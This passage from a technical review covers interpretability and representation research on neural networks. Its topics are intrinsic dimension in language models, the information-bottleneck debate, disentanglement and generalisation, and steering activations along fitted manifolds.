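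Joshi and colleagues also changed the prompt while keeping the model the same. Adding solved examples before a question lowered the last layer's dimension. On arithmetic problems with up to 50 examples, larger models generally became more accurate as their dimension fell, although smaller ones eventually became less accurate. Comparing each model with itself avoids differences between models, but the examples also change the text. If every question follows the same examples, the prompts share more words, which could lower the dimension even if the model's reasoning does not improve.

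### The peak in the middle layers

Within a language model, intrinsic dimension usually rises to a peak in the middle layers and then falls. In *Emergence of a high-dimensional abstraction phase in language transformers* (2025), Cheng and colleagues found that this peak coincides with the layers where complex linguistic tasks first become solvable, according to probes and other tests.

Marco Baroni, Cheng and colleagues repeated part of this work with six models in *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*. They trained probes to detect sentences with two neighbouring words swapped, two clauses in reverse order, or a word replaced by one that doesn't fit. The results were somewhat noisy, but accuracy tended to be highest around the peak in intrinsic dimension. The probes were nonlinear, so part of their accuracy may come from what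 they learned themselves, as Hewitt and Liang's control tasks showed for ELMo.

Joshi and colleagues applied the model's own output weights, rather than a trained probe, to the activity at each layer. This gives the answer the model would produce if it stopped there. On MMLU, the sharpest rise in accuracy always came after the peak in dimension. They describe the evidence as correlational, and depth alone could explain the order, because anything that peaks in the middle of a network will come before anything that rises near its end. On arithmetic problems, accuracy in the larger models instead began to rise just after the dimension reached a low.

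The two groups also measured different signals. Joshi and colleagues found a clear peak in the output of the feedforward blocks but smoother changes in the residual stream. Baroni and colleagues found their peak in the residual stream.

The peak is also probably not a peak in *dimension*, since Schulte and Rügamer proved that almost no standard network can produce such a rise. According to *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, estimates based on nearest neighbours can rise because a layer stretches the representation and changes the ratios between distances. The peak may still be a useful landmark, since it appears in many models, but its height does not necessarily measure the number of independent directions.

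### Harder sentences in six language models

Baroni and colleagues' main experiment kept the model fixed and changed the sentences. They built pairs of English sentences in which one member is more complex according to linguistic theory or studies of human readers:

- *Coordination and subordination.* "The blacksmith is babbling and the banker is listening" places two clauses side by side. Replacing "and" with "that" puts the second clause inside the first. The main test used four clauses.
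- *Right-branching and centre-embedding.* "The politicians advised the potters that were waiting" is easier than "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting", which separates the potters from their verb.
- *Unambiguous and ambiguous attachment.* In "The boy of the mother who gave birth got cold", only the mother can have given birth. If "friend" replaces "boy", the sentence has two readings.

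The models were Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B, OLMo 2 13B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B. At each layer, the researchers applied TwoNN to the activity at the last token. They used the peak in dimension for ordinary text as a reference point and looked for the layers where the harder sentences had a higher dimension than the easier ones.

| Harder sentence | Before the peak | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
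| Subordination | About the same as coordination | Higher |
| Centre-embedding | Higher | About the same, or lower in four of six models |
| Ambiguous attachment | Slightly higher | Slightly higher |

For subordination, the two curves usually separated at or just before the peak, but much earlier in Qwen. The difference between them grew with the depth of nesting. It was clear in all six models with four clauses, weaker and present in most models with three, and small or absent with two.

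The coordinated and subordinated sentences differ only in one repeated word, "and" or "that", so the difference in dimension might come from the word "that" rather than from nesting. To test this, Baroni and colleagues also joined the clauses with "or". Sentences with "or" had a lower dimension than those with "that", which supports nesting as the explanation. But in every model except Pythia, sentences with "or" had a higher dimension than those with "and", which have the same structure, so grammatical structure is not the only thing that changes the estimate. Baroni and colleagues suggest that "or" is more complex in meaning because it introduces alternatives.

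The reversal for centre-embedding was unexpected, because the easier, right-branching sentence had the higher dimension in the later layers of four models. Baroni and colleagues explain this by the position of the last token, which is inside the nested clause ("that were waiting") in a right-branching sentence but in the main clause in a centre-embedded one. Later layers would then respond to nesting at the point of measurement, as they do for subordination.

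To check this, they tested sentences such as "The politicians that were waiting advised the potters", which are also easy but don't end inside a nested clause. These had a consistently lower dimension than the centre-embedded sentences, with no reversal after the peak. The result fits the explanation, but these sentences also end in a noun, whereas both sentences in the original pair end in a verb form. Baroni and colleagues warn that the final words may affect the dimension in their ambiguity data. The same could be true here, so matching the last words would make the test stronger.

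The researchers also compared the two members of each pair with a measure called information imbalance. For each sentence in set $A$, one finds its nearest neighbour, looks up how near the matching sentence is in set $B$, and averages these ranks:

$$\Delta(A\to B) = \frac{2}{N}\times \text{mean rank in } B.$$

The value is close to 0 when the neighbours match and close to 1 when they are unrelated. With 10,000 sentences, a value of 0.1 means that the nearest neighbour in $A$ is on average about the 500th nearest in $B$. All the values were low, as expected for sentences with nearly the same words.

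In five of the six models, however, the values became unequal around the peak. Neighbours among the subordinated sentences predicted neighbours among the coordinated ones better than the reverse. This fits the idea that a subordinated sentence conveys most of what the coordinated one does and also specifies what the blacksmith is babbling. Centre-embedded and right-branching sentences, which have nearly the same meaning, showed no such asymmetry.

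### Length, sample size and surprisal

Length affected dimension more than difficulty did. Passages of 100 words had the highest dimension, followed by the four-clause sentences of about 18 words, and then the shorter sentences. A study that compared long, difficult texts with short, easy ones could therefore find that dimension rises with difficulty even if only length affected it. Baroni and colleagues avoided this confound by keeping the members of each pair equal or nearly equal in length.

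The number of sentences also affects the estimated dimension. The ambiguous and unambiguous sentences average 13 words, but their dimension was no higher than that of the 8-word centre-embedded ones. Baroni and colleagues think this is probably because each estimate for the ambiguity data used 2,176 sentences, compared with 10,000 for the others. Sample size and length also affect comparisons between the datasets in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, which contain between 872 and 7,600 questions and differ more than tenfold in average prompt length, so comparing models on the same dataset is safer.

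Surprisal is harder to rule out. The surprisal of a token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it, so unexpected text has high surprisal. Baroni and colleagues measured it to check that the models also find the harder sentences harder, and in all six models they did. But this means that the dimension could be responding to unpredictable words instead of grammatical complexity. The sizes of the differences are consistent with this:

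| Harder sentence | Extra surprisal per token, in nats | Difference in dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Subordination | 0.24 to 0.76 | Clearest and most consistent |
| Centre-embedding | 0.14 to 0.40 | Limited to the earlier layers |
| Ambiguous attachment | 0.02 to 0.11 | Small |

In Llama, for example, the difference for subordination is 0.26 nats, so the model assigned each token a probability about 23 per cent lower on average. Cheng and colleagues had already found in 2023 that dimension correlates with surprisal.

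However, surprisal cannot explain all the differences in dimension. In the later layers of four models, right-branching sentences had a higher dimension despite having lower surprisal. The short sentences in that contrast also had more surprisal per token than the four-clause sentences, but a lower dimension. A stronger test would match subordinated and coordinated sentences on average surprisal and check whether their dimensions still differ. This would have to be done with sets of sentences, because TwoNN gives one dimension per set, not one per sentence.

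### Removing one layer at a time

Baroni and colleagues also tested whether the layers around the peak affect the model's output. They removed each layer in turn, passing the activity from the layer before it straight to the layer after it, and scored the layer by the fraction of sentences for which the model still predicted the same next token.

Removing a layer tended to change the prediction more often for subordinated sentences than for coordinated ones. In four of the six models, the score also dropped clearly when the removed layer was in the peak region. In Qwen, the drop for subordinated sentences came just after the peak. In Gemma, it came late in the peak and was larger for coordinated sentences, the opposite of what one would expect. Measuring the KL divergence between the original and new output probabilities gave similar results.

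Baroni and colleagues call this a proof of concept for a causal link between the peak and behaviour. The experiment is good evidence that the layers around the peak matter to the output in most of these models. The evidence about dimension is much weaker, because removing a layer removes everything it does, and the experiment did not change dimension separately. The test also measures sensitivity rather than accuracy, since a prediction can change without getting worse.

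Surprisal could also contribute to this result. If a model's next-word prediction is less certain after a subordinated sentence, a smaller disturbance is enough to change the top prediction. Suppose the two most likely words have probabilities of 0.35 and 0.30 after one sentence, and 0.80 and 0.10 after another. The same disturbance is more likely to reverse their order after the first sentence, even if the layer has no special role in processing nested clauses.

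Centre-embedded and ambiguous sentences also differed from their easier versions in dimension, but removing layers affected both members of each pair about equally. So in these experiments, a higher dimension at a layer did not reliably mean that the output depended more on that layer.

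## Training experiments on statistical dependence

A correlation across trained networks cannot establish whether a property helps a network generalise. Training networks with and without the property gives stronger evidence. Many such experiments have tested two claims about statistical dependence. One is that networks generalise because their layers discard information about the input. The other is that networks learn new tasks from fewer examples when the units of a representation vary independently.

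### The information bottleneck

To recognise a handwritten 7, a network needs to know the shape of the strokes but not their thickness. In 1999, Naftali Tishby and colleagues expressed this idea as a trade-off. The best summary $T$ of an input $X$ for predicting a label $Y$ is the one that minimises

$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y).$$

The first term is how much information the summary keeps about the input, the second is how much it keeps about the label, and $\beta$ sets their relative weight. They called this trade-off the information bottleneck.

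Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, treated each layer of a network as such a summary and tracked both quantities during training. Their networks learned to sort the 4,096 possible patterns of 12 binary inputs into two classes, using layers that narrowed from 12 neurons to 2. Each hidden unit applied the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. To calculate mutual information, they divided each unit's range into 30 equal bins and counted how often the patterns fell into each combination of bins. They could run every pattern through the network, so they did not have to estimate mutual information from a sample and avoided the limits of doing so.

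Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained 50 networks from different random starting weights, and training had two phases in all of them. The layers gained information about the label for the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), then lost information about the input over thousands more. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby called this second phase compression and believed it was "largely responsible for the absence of overfitting" in deep learning. They attributed compression to the noise in stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each small random batch of examples.

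One of Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's own results already complicated this explanation. When they trained networks on only 5 per cent of the patterns, compression also removed information about the label, and they attributed the overfitting largely to the compression phase.

### How bins can produce compression

In a simple example, one tanh unit receives four equally likely inputs, −3, −1, 1 and 3, and multiplies each by a weight that grows during training. The input determines which bin the unit's output falls into, so the mutual information between input and bin equals the entropy of the bins. The table shows this mutual information for two bin widths, with the bins starting at −1 in both cases.

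| Weight | Activations | Information, bins 0.5 wide | Information, bins 0.02 wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | ±0.05, ±0.15 | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| 0.2 | ±0.20, ±0.54 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| 2 | ±0.964, ±0.99999 | 1 bit | 2 bits |

With wide bins, the estimated information about the input rises and then falls, which looks like a fitting phase followed by compression, but with narrow bins the estimate never changes. In the last row, the same four activations give 1 bit or 2 bits depending on the bin width. The true value is 2 bits throughout, because each input always produces a different activation. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's bins were 0.067 wide, so 0.964 and 0.99999 would fall into the same bin.

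A ReLU unit's activation, by contrast, has no upper limit. The two negative inputs both give 0, and the activations for the two positive inputs move further apart as the weight grows. With bins 0.5 wide, the information rises from 0 to 0.81 to 1.5 bits and never falls.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019, first published 2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, used a one-unit model like this to explain what they had found in full networks. They reproduced the compression with the original code, but when they replaced tanh with ReLUs, information about the input rose in every ReLU layer and did not fall. They found the same contrast on handwritten digits, and with two estimators that don't use bins. They also spaced the tanh network's bins evenly along each unit's total input instead of its activation, which makes the bins narrower near activations of −1 and 1. Most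 layers then showed no compression, although the network and its behaviour were the same.

A more accurate estimate of mutual information would not help, because the true value does not change during training. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) explain why this is so for a network that has no internal noise and whose units have a strictly increasing activation function such as tanh. If the inputs are continuous, the activity could in principle reveal them to unlimited precision, so the mutual information is infinite. If the inputs come from a finite list, almost any set of weights gives each input its own pattern of activity, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the inputs. For 4,096 equally likely inputs, that is 12 bits, or about 8.3 nats. When Saxe and colleagues used bins as fine as the computer's precision,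 most layers stayed at 12 bits until the end of training.

The critique met a sharp response. According to *Information Bottleneck* (2021), a paper on networks whose activity takes only discrete values, the reply to Saxe and colleagues was that they "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly". This misses their main point, which is that one must add bins or noise to get a finite and changing number, and that the choice determines the result. They illustrated it with linear networks, for which they could calculate the mutual information exactly once they had assumed a level of noise. For one linear unit with activity of variance $v$ and added noise of variance 1, it is

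$$I(X;T) = \tfrac12\log_2(1+v).$$

With $v=1$ this is 0.5 bits. Scaling the unit up tenfold, as in the example of the square and the rectangle, raises it to 3.3 bits but leaves the network's output unchanged. The added noise therefore removes the invariance that made the measure attractive for comparing networks.

### What the binned values track

The fall in the binned values still reflects a real change in the network. To study it, Goldfeld and colleagues built networks that add random noise to every hidden unit while they run, so that mutual information is finite and describes how the network works. Small amounts of noise hardly affected behaviour. On handwritten digits, a network made about 50 errors on the validation images both without noise and with noise of standard deviation 0.05. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the errors rose to about 2,200.

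In the noisy version of Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's network, information about the input fell when inputs from the same class moved so close together in activity space that the noise made them hard to tell apart. Binned entropy also fell as these clusters tightened, because more inputs shared a bin. Goldfeld and colleagues conclude that earlier researchers had measured clustering and mistaken it for a loss of information.

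Binned entropy works as a measure of clustering only in narrow layers. A layer of 128 units with two bins each has $2^{128}$ possible combinations, so nearly every image gets its own combination. In the digit network, the binned entropy of every layer stayed close to 9.21 nats throughout training, which is the entropy of 10,000 equally likely images. Yet the distances between pairs of images showed clear clusters in the later layers.

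Clustering also explains why the activation function affects compression without fully determining it. A tanh unit pushes large inputs towards −1 or 1, which brings them together, while a ReLU lets them spread out. But Saxe and colleagues' contrast between tanh and ReLU is only a tendency. Goldfeld and colleagues constructed a small network with leaky ReLUs, which never level off, and it also compressed. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell, 2019) used estimators adapted to the range of activity in each network and found compression in networks whose units don't saturate. The amount varied between activation functions and between random starting weights.

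### Whether compression helps a network generalise

Compression could still cause good generalisation under another name, since clustering by class sounds useful. Saxe and colleagues tested this by looking for all four combinations of compression and generalisation, and they found them:

| | Generalised well | Overfitted |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed | tanh network on the original task | tanh network trained on 30% of the data |
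| Did not compress | ReLU network; a linear network | Linear network with as many examples as inputs |

Compression is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for generalisation, at least as these researchers measured it. They also tested whether the randomness of stochastic gradient descent causes compression, as had been proposed. They removed that randomness by training on the full dataset at every step, and tanh networks still compressed about as much as before.

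A network has to ignore irrelevant inputs, and Saxe and colleagues found a form of compression consistent with this. They trained a linear network on 100 inputs, of which only 30 affected the answer. Its hidden layer lost information about the other 70, while its total information about the input did not fall. The loss happened during fitting, not in a later phase. Total mutual information can therefore fail to show the selection that the theory was meant to explain.

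Goldfeld and colleagues came closest to changing compression directly. They trained their noisy tanh network with a penalty that kept its weight matrices nearly orthonormal, which stopped most units from saturating. Compression disappeared, and test accuracy rose from 97 to 98 per cent. Without the penalty, the test loss began to rise around epoch 3,200, while two layers were compressing.

However, the penalty is a form of regularisation, which often improves generalisation for other reasons. Chelombiev and colleagues instead penalised the squared size of the weights, and found that this prevented overfitting while increasing compression. Both penalties helped, but they moved compression in opposite directions, so neither experiment isolates the effect of compression. Chelombiev and colleagues also report a positive correlation between compression and generalisation, but only for the last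 layer. This is narrower than the original claim about how deep networks learn in general, and the correlation may reflect how well the last layer separates the classes.

### Sharper discrimination near category boundaries

Information about the *label* is less troublesome than information about the input because it can never exceed the label's entropy. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal, 2025) presents a more recent theory that links this quantity to something psychologists can observe in people.

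They consider a network with slightly noisy activity. Let $S$ be the input, $R$ the activity of the last layer before the decision, $Y$ the category and $g$ the probabilities that the network outputs. When the network trains on the usual cross-entropy loss, the average loss above the lowest achievable value splits into two parts:

$$\text{cost} = \big[I(Y;S) - I(Y;R)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(Y\mid R)\,\|\,g(Y\mid R)\big)\big].$$

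The bracketed term is the information about the category that the network loses before its last layer, and the other term measures how badly the output uses what remains. The data fix $I(Y;S)$, so a network that minimises the loss function must maximise $I(Y;R)$. This calculation does not require the network to discard information about the input.

The theory becomes testable when the network is wide and its noise is weak. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal show that the best network is then most sensitive to small changes in the input where those changes matter most for the category. They express both kinds of sensitivity as Fisher information, which measures how sharply a probability distribution changes when the input changes slightly. Suppose there are two categories, and the probability $p$ of the first follows a logistic curve of steepness $k$ along some feature. The Fisher information about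 the category is then

$$F = k^2\,p(1-p).$$

The Fisher information about the category is $0.25k^2$ at the boundary, where $p=0.5$, and about $0.01k^2$, or 25 times smaller, where the category is 99 per cent certain. The ability to discriminate two nearby inputs grows with the square root of the Fisher information in the neural activity. If that matched the Fisher information about the category, two inputs at the boundary would be about five times as easy to tell apart as an equally spaced pair where the category is 99 per cent certain.

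People show a similar pattern, known as categorical perception. They discriminate two stimuli better when the stimuli belong to different categories than when they belong to the same one, even if the physical difference is the same. They also react more slowly to stimuli near the category boundary. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal trained networks on artificial categories and handwritten digits, and found that the two kinds of Fisher information came to match and were highest roughly along the boundaries.

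Psychologists knew about categorical perception long before this theory, and other theories also try to explain it, so the agreement with human behaviour is only modest evidence for it. A more distinctive prediction is that sensitivity should peak slightly to one side of the boundary when one category is more spread out than the other. An experiment with people could test this, although the predicted shift is usually small. The theory describes a network that has adapted to the whole distribution of inputs, so it does not explain why a network trained on a limited sample generalises.

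### Independent units and disentanglement

Dependence between the units of one representation has its own measure, total correlation:

$$\mathrm{TC} = \sum_i H(z_i) - H(z_1,\dots,z_k).$$

Total correlation is zero when the units $z_1,\dots,z_k$ are independent, and for two units it equals their mutual information. Researchers became interested in it because of *disentanglement*, the idea that each unit should represent one factor of variation, such as an object's size or colour. They expected a disentangled representation to make new tasks easier to learn, because a later stage could read each factor from its own unit.

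Many methods for learning such representations modify the variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that reduces each image to a few *latent* units and then reconstructs the image from them. For each latent unit, the first half of the network outputs a mean and a variance, and the second half receives a random sample from a distribution with that mean and variance. Several methods add a penalty that pushes the samples of different units towards independence.

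Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, tested this approach with a theorem and a very large experiment. The theorem concerns methods that see only images, without labels for the factors. Suppose two factors $a$ and $b$, say size and brightness, are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1. Then

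$$\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}$$

are also independent Gaussian variables with variance 1. A representation with these two units has a total correlation of zero, yet changing the size alone changes both units. The theorem extends this to any set of two or more independent factors that has a probability density. There are always infinitely many ways to mix the factors completely and still produce exactly the same distribution of images. No method can choose the right one from the images alone, unless it builds in assumptions that happen to suit the data. Locatello and colleagues accept that such assumptions may exist for real images.

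The experiment included more than 12,000 models, trained using six methods, six penalty strengths, 50 random seeds and seven image datasets. A stronger penalty generally reduced the total correlation of the samples, as intended. But the total correlation of the means, which researchers usually take as the representation, generally rose.

The samples can be almost independent while the means are not, because sampling adds independent noise to each unit. Suppose the means of two units each have a variance of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.9, and sampling adds noise with a variance of 0.9 to each unit. The correlation between the samples is then 0.09. If the variables are Gaussian, the total correlation is 0.004 nats for the samples and 0.83 nats for the means. DIP-VAE-I, the one method that avoided this problem, penalises correlations between the means directly.

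Locatello and colleagues found that the choice of method explained, on average, 37 per cent of the variance in disentanglement scores, less than penalty strength and random seed combined. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, and the random seed accounted for the rest. They found no reliable way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels.

They then tested whether disentanglement helps classifiers learn from fewer labelled examples. For each model, they trained classifiers to recover the true factors from the representation, and divided the accuracy with 100 labelled examples by the accuracy with 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. They advise caution about this negative result because few of their models were well disentangled.

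### Faster learning, but not on new combinations

Two of the same researchers, with van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues, soon found a benefit on a harder task, reported in *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (2019). They built puzzles like those in some intelligence tests. Each puzzle shows a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing, and the solver chooses from six candidates. In every row, one to three factors stay constant, such as the object's colour, and the answer has to continue the pattern. The researchers trained 360 VAEs on the individual pictures, froze them, and trained ten reasoning networks on each, for a total of 3,600.

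Up to about 20,000 training steps (640,000 puzzles, at 32 per step), the reasoning networks were more accurate when they used more disentangled representations. By 100,000 steps, this correlation was no longer strong, and the VAE's reconstruction quality predicted accuracy better, presumably because a network with enough examples can untangle a representation for itself but cannot restore missing information. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) repeated the experiment using VAEs trained with limited supervision and also found the benefit only with little training.

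The result also depended on the measure of disentanglement. The two scores that correlated most strongly with accuracy are computed by holding one factor of the image fixed, varying the others, and testing whether a classifier can identify the fixed factor from the representation. The mutual information gap, which compares the two units that carry the most information about a factor, correlated only weakly with accuracy. The experiment compared existing VAEs and did not change disentanglement alone. However, most of the VAEs reconstructed their pictures well, so differences in how much information they kept probably do not explain the early advantage.

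Montero, Ludwig and colleagues tested whether disentanglement helps networks generalise to new combinations of familiar factors in *The role of disentanglement in generalisation* (2021). If it does, a network that has seen red squares and blue circles, and represents colour and shape in separate units, should be able to handle a blue square. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) summarises this and their later work as showing that more disentanglement did not necessarily lead to better generalisation of this kind.

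*Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) indicates how large the failure can be. Classifiers used the representation of a β-VAE, a common disentanglement method, to identify both the shape and size of an object. Their scores are adjusted so that guessing gives 0.

| Dataset | Randomly chosen test images | New combinations of shape and size |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 89% | 0% |
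| 3dshapes | 100% | 15% |
| MPI3D | 91% | 2% |

These figures show that a β-VAE's representation does not guarantee success on new combinations. Unlike Montero and colleagues' results, though, they don't come from comparing more and less disentangled versions of that representation.

The reasoning and combination results are compatible. Van Steenkiste and colleagues made new puzzles from the same kinds of picture throughout, so they tested how quickly a network learns to use a representation that already works. New combinations also test whether the VAE represents unfamiliar images correctly. A low total correlation on familiar images doesn't ensure this, because total correlation describes only the images used to calculate it.

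*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* describes the link between disentanglement and compositionality as still under debate. It notes that Montero and colleagues studied only unsupervised models and models that represent objects in separate slots. It also cites work in which representations that separated the factors failed on new combinations because the network had memorised examples or relied on shortcuts. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) also calls the relationship unclear. According to that paper, later work by Montero and colleagues found that highly disentangled models can still fail when factors interact, for example when the effect of one factor on the image depends on another.

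### Dependence peaks in reasoning models

More recently, Qian and colleagues studied reasoning models, which are language models that write out long working before they answer. In *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (2025), they used HSIC to estimate how strongly a model's activity at each step depends on the correct answer. The dependence rose sharply at certain steps. To interpret these peaks, they applied the model's output weights to the activity there to see which tokens it favoured. Most were words such as "So", "Hmm" and "Wait", which often come before a new step or a re-examination of an earlier one. They call these thinking tokens.

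They then prevented the models from generating these tokens. Performance on reasoning tasks fell, whereas suppressing other tokens had little effect. The drop therefore cannot be explained by restricting the vocabulary in general, and the experiment links the peaks to behaviour more closely than a correlation would.

The experiment restricted which words the model could write, so it did not directly test the effect of the dependence that HSIC measures. A model that cannot write "Wait" may stop checking its work, which would lower its accuracy whether or not HSIC had peaked at that word. One could separate the two explanations by suppressing "Wait" only at peaks in some runs and only away from peaks in others, equally often in both. If the peaks matter, suppression at peaks should lower accuracy more. HSIC also depends on the kernel and on the scale of the activity, so it would help to check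 whether the same peaks appear with other kernels and after rescaling every step to the same size.

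## Interventions on activations

To test whether a network's internal activity affects its output, a researcher has to change that activity directly. She runs the network on an input, overwrites some of the activity at one layer, and lets the remaining layers finish. The input and weights stay the same, so any change in the output comes from the edit. Stopping a reasoning model from writing "Wait" isn't enough, because it changes the model's words without testing whether the activity behind them mattered. Correlations can't establish a causal effect either, as the earlier example of spillover activity showed.

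Researchers can *patch* in activity recorded on another input, *ablate* activity by deleting it or replacing it with an average, or *steer* by moving the activity along a chosen path.

None of these edits can test a scalar such as dimension by itself. Suppose a network's hidden layer forms the square from the earlier sections, and its output is the first neuron's activity. Silencing the first neuron destroys the output, while silencing the second has no effect on it. Either edit lowers the participation ratio from 2 to 1, so the drop in dimension cannot explain the difference. Interventions therefore usually test a claim about a particular direction, curve or subspace (all the patterns that combinations of a few chosen directions can produce).

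### Steering around the week

In the standard example, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B simple sums with days of the week (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*). When they plotted the activations along the two directions of greatest variance, the days formed a ring in many layers but not all. Engels and colleagues also ablated the model's own representation and wrote the circle in directly, according to *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026).

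Wurgaft and colleagues built a fuller test with Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers:

1. Ask questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" Record the activity at layer 28 and the output probabilities of the seven weekdays, with an eighth entry for all other words.
2. Reduce the activity to 64 dimensions with PCA, then average it over all questions with the same answer. This gives seven average patterns, or *centroids*.
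3. Fit a smooth closed curve through the centroids in calendar order. This is the activation manifold.
4. Average the output probabilities in the same way, take their square roots, and fit a second curve. This is the behaviour manifold.

The Hellinger distance, a standard distance between probability distributions, is the straight-line distance between the square roots of the probabilities, up to a constant factor. The output curve also forms a loop, because a model that answers "Friday" gives much of the remaining probability to Thursday and Saturday.

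For pairs of days, distances along the activation curve had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the output curve, while straight-line distances between activations had a correlation of 0.89. For pairs of months, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.53.

These comparisons involve no intervention. To steer from one day to another, Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the layer's activity with each of 50 points on a path between the two centroids. A straight path from $h_0$ to $h_1$ consists of the points

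$$(1-t)\,h_0 + t\,h_1, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1,$$

whereas a curved path follows the fitted ring. On an ideal ring of radius 1, the halfway point of the straight path from Monday to Thursday lies 0.22 from the centre and 0.8 from the nearest day. The halfway point of the curved path lies on the ring between Tuesday and Wednesday, 0.45 from each.

Steering along the curve moved the probability smoothly from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. Steering along the straight line made the probability jump between non-adjacent days, and in some tasks unrelated words became more probable near the midpoint than any single answer.

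To put a number on this, they measured how far each steered output $p$ was from the nearest output $q$ on the behaviour manifold, using

$$D(p,q) = -\log\sum_i\sqrt{p_i\,q_i}.$$

The distance between identical distributions is 0. If steering splits the probability equally between Monday and Thursday, and a natural output gives 0.9 to Monday and 0.05 each to Sunday and Tuesday, the distance is 0.40. Accumulating the distance over the path gives a score that is low when the steered outputs resemble natural ones.

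Finally, they ran the test in reverse. They chose a path along the *output* curve and searched for activations that would produce it. They then used $R^2$ to measure how closely the path of these activations followed the activation curve, where 1 is a perfect match. Each table cell lists the value for the straight path second.

| Task | Correlation of distances | Departure from natural outputs | Reverse test, $R^2$ |
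|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99, 0.89 | 0.34, 0.93 | 0.77, 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89, 0.53 | 0.36, 1.09 | 0.75, 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999, 0.71 | 2.42, 6.95 | 0.78, 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999, 0.36 | 5.21, 13.49 | 0.47, 0.24 |

Steering along the curve kept outputs about 2.8 times closer to natural ones on average. The curve also did better in the reverse test in all four tasks, but the match was weak in the age task, where more than half of the variation along the activation curve was unexplained.

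Wurgaft and colleagues extended the test to a surface. They assigned arbitrary words to the points of a five-by-five grid, and the model learned the layout from a long random walk between neighbouring points. After fitting a two-dimensional sheet to the activations, they could change the model's horizontal position on the grid with little change in its vertical position, and vice versa. The grid existed only in the prompt, so the model cannot have learned this geometry from its training text.

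### How much of the result is built in

The correlations for letters and ages are less impressive than they look, because the researchers supplied the order of the items when they fitted both curves, and any two curves that pass through 91 ages in the same order will have similar distances between those ages. Suppose the steps between neighbouring ages alternate between lengths 1 and 2 on one curve, and between 2 and 1 on the other. The step lengths are then perfectly *negatively* correlated, but the distances between all pairs of ages still have a correlation above 0.999.

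The comparison also favours the curve because straight-line distances don't benefit from the known order. A ring's curvature alone doesn't explain the lower correlation for straight-line distances. For 7 or 12 points evenly spaced around a perfect circle, straight-line distances have a correlation of at least 0.97 with distances around the circle. The observed correlations of 0.89 and 0.53 mean that the days and months form uneven or warped rings.

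Part of the steering result is also expected. The centroid for Wednesday averages activity that leads the model to answer "Wednesday", so writing it into the network should produce that answer, whatever shape the seven centroids form. The curve passes through every intermediate centroid, while the straight line misses them all. Steering along short straight segments from each day's centroid to the next would show whether the smooth curve adds anything beyond passing through the centroids in the right order.

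Layer 28 is close to the output, where one would expect activity and output probabilities to have related shapes. Nielsen and colleagues' theorem, for example, relates the last layer to the log-probabilities of all the labels. A match in an early or middle layer would be more informative about how the model computes its answer.

A further weakness of the reverse test is that many activation paths can produce the same outputs, because the search for activations ran in 32 dimensions while the weekday output has only seven free values (eight probabilities that add up to 1). Which path the search finds depends partly on where it starts. The 32 dimensions also came from the space used to fit the activation curve, so the search could not find solutions outside that space.

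Wurgaft and colleagues also tested a network that predicts the next video frame of a small car in a valley. They fitted a curve to the image encoder's activity as the car's position changed, and found a correlation of 0.99 between distances on the activation and behaviour manifolds. But the "behaviour" here was a set of probabilities calculated from the activations,

$$p_b = \frac{\exp(-\lVert v-\mu_b\rVert/\tau)}{\sum_{b'}\exp(-\lVert v-\mu_{b'}\rVert/\tau)},$$

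where $v$ is the activation, $\mu_b$ is the average activation for position $b$ and $\tau$ is a constant. The correlation compares the activations with a function of themselves, so it is no evidence about the network's output.

The predicted frames are better evidence because the network produced them. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes the same experiment. Steering along the curve moved the car smoothly up and down the hill. Steering along a straight path garbled the picture, and the car sometimes jumped to another place when the path crossed the activation for a different position.

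All these tasks have a known structure that appears directly in the answer. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that for abstract concepts such as refusal or sycophancy, nobody yet knows whether a similar curve exists or how to recognise it in the output. They also fixed the number of dimensions in advance (one for a ring, two for a grid), so successful steering does not validate a dimension estimator such as TwoNN.

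### Curves found without labels

Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, removed the need for labelled centroids and a known order. They trained a small encoder network to give each activation new coordinates, in which the distance between two activations should match the Hellinger distance between the outputs they produce. A straight line in the new coordinates then corresponds to a curved path through the original activations. They had to supply only the list of possible answers, such as the seven weekdays.

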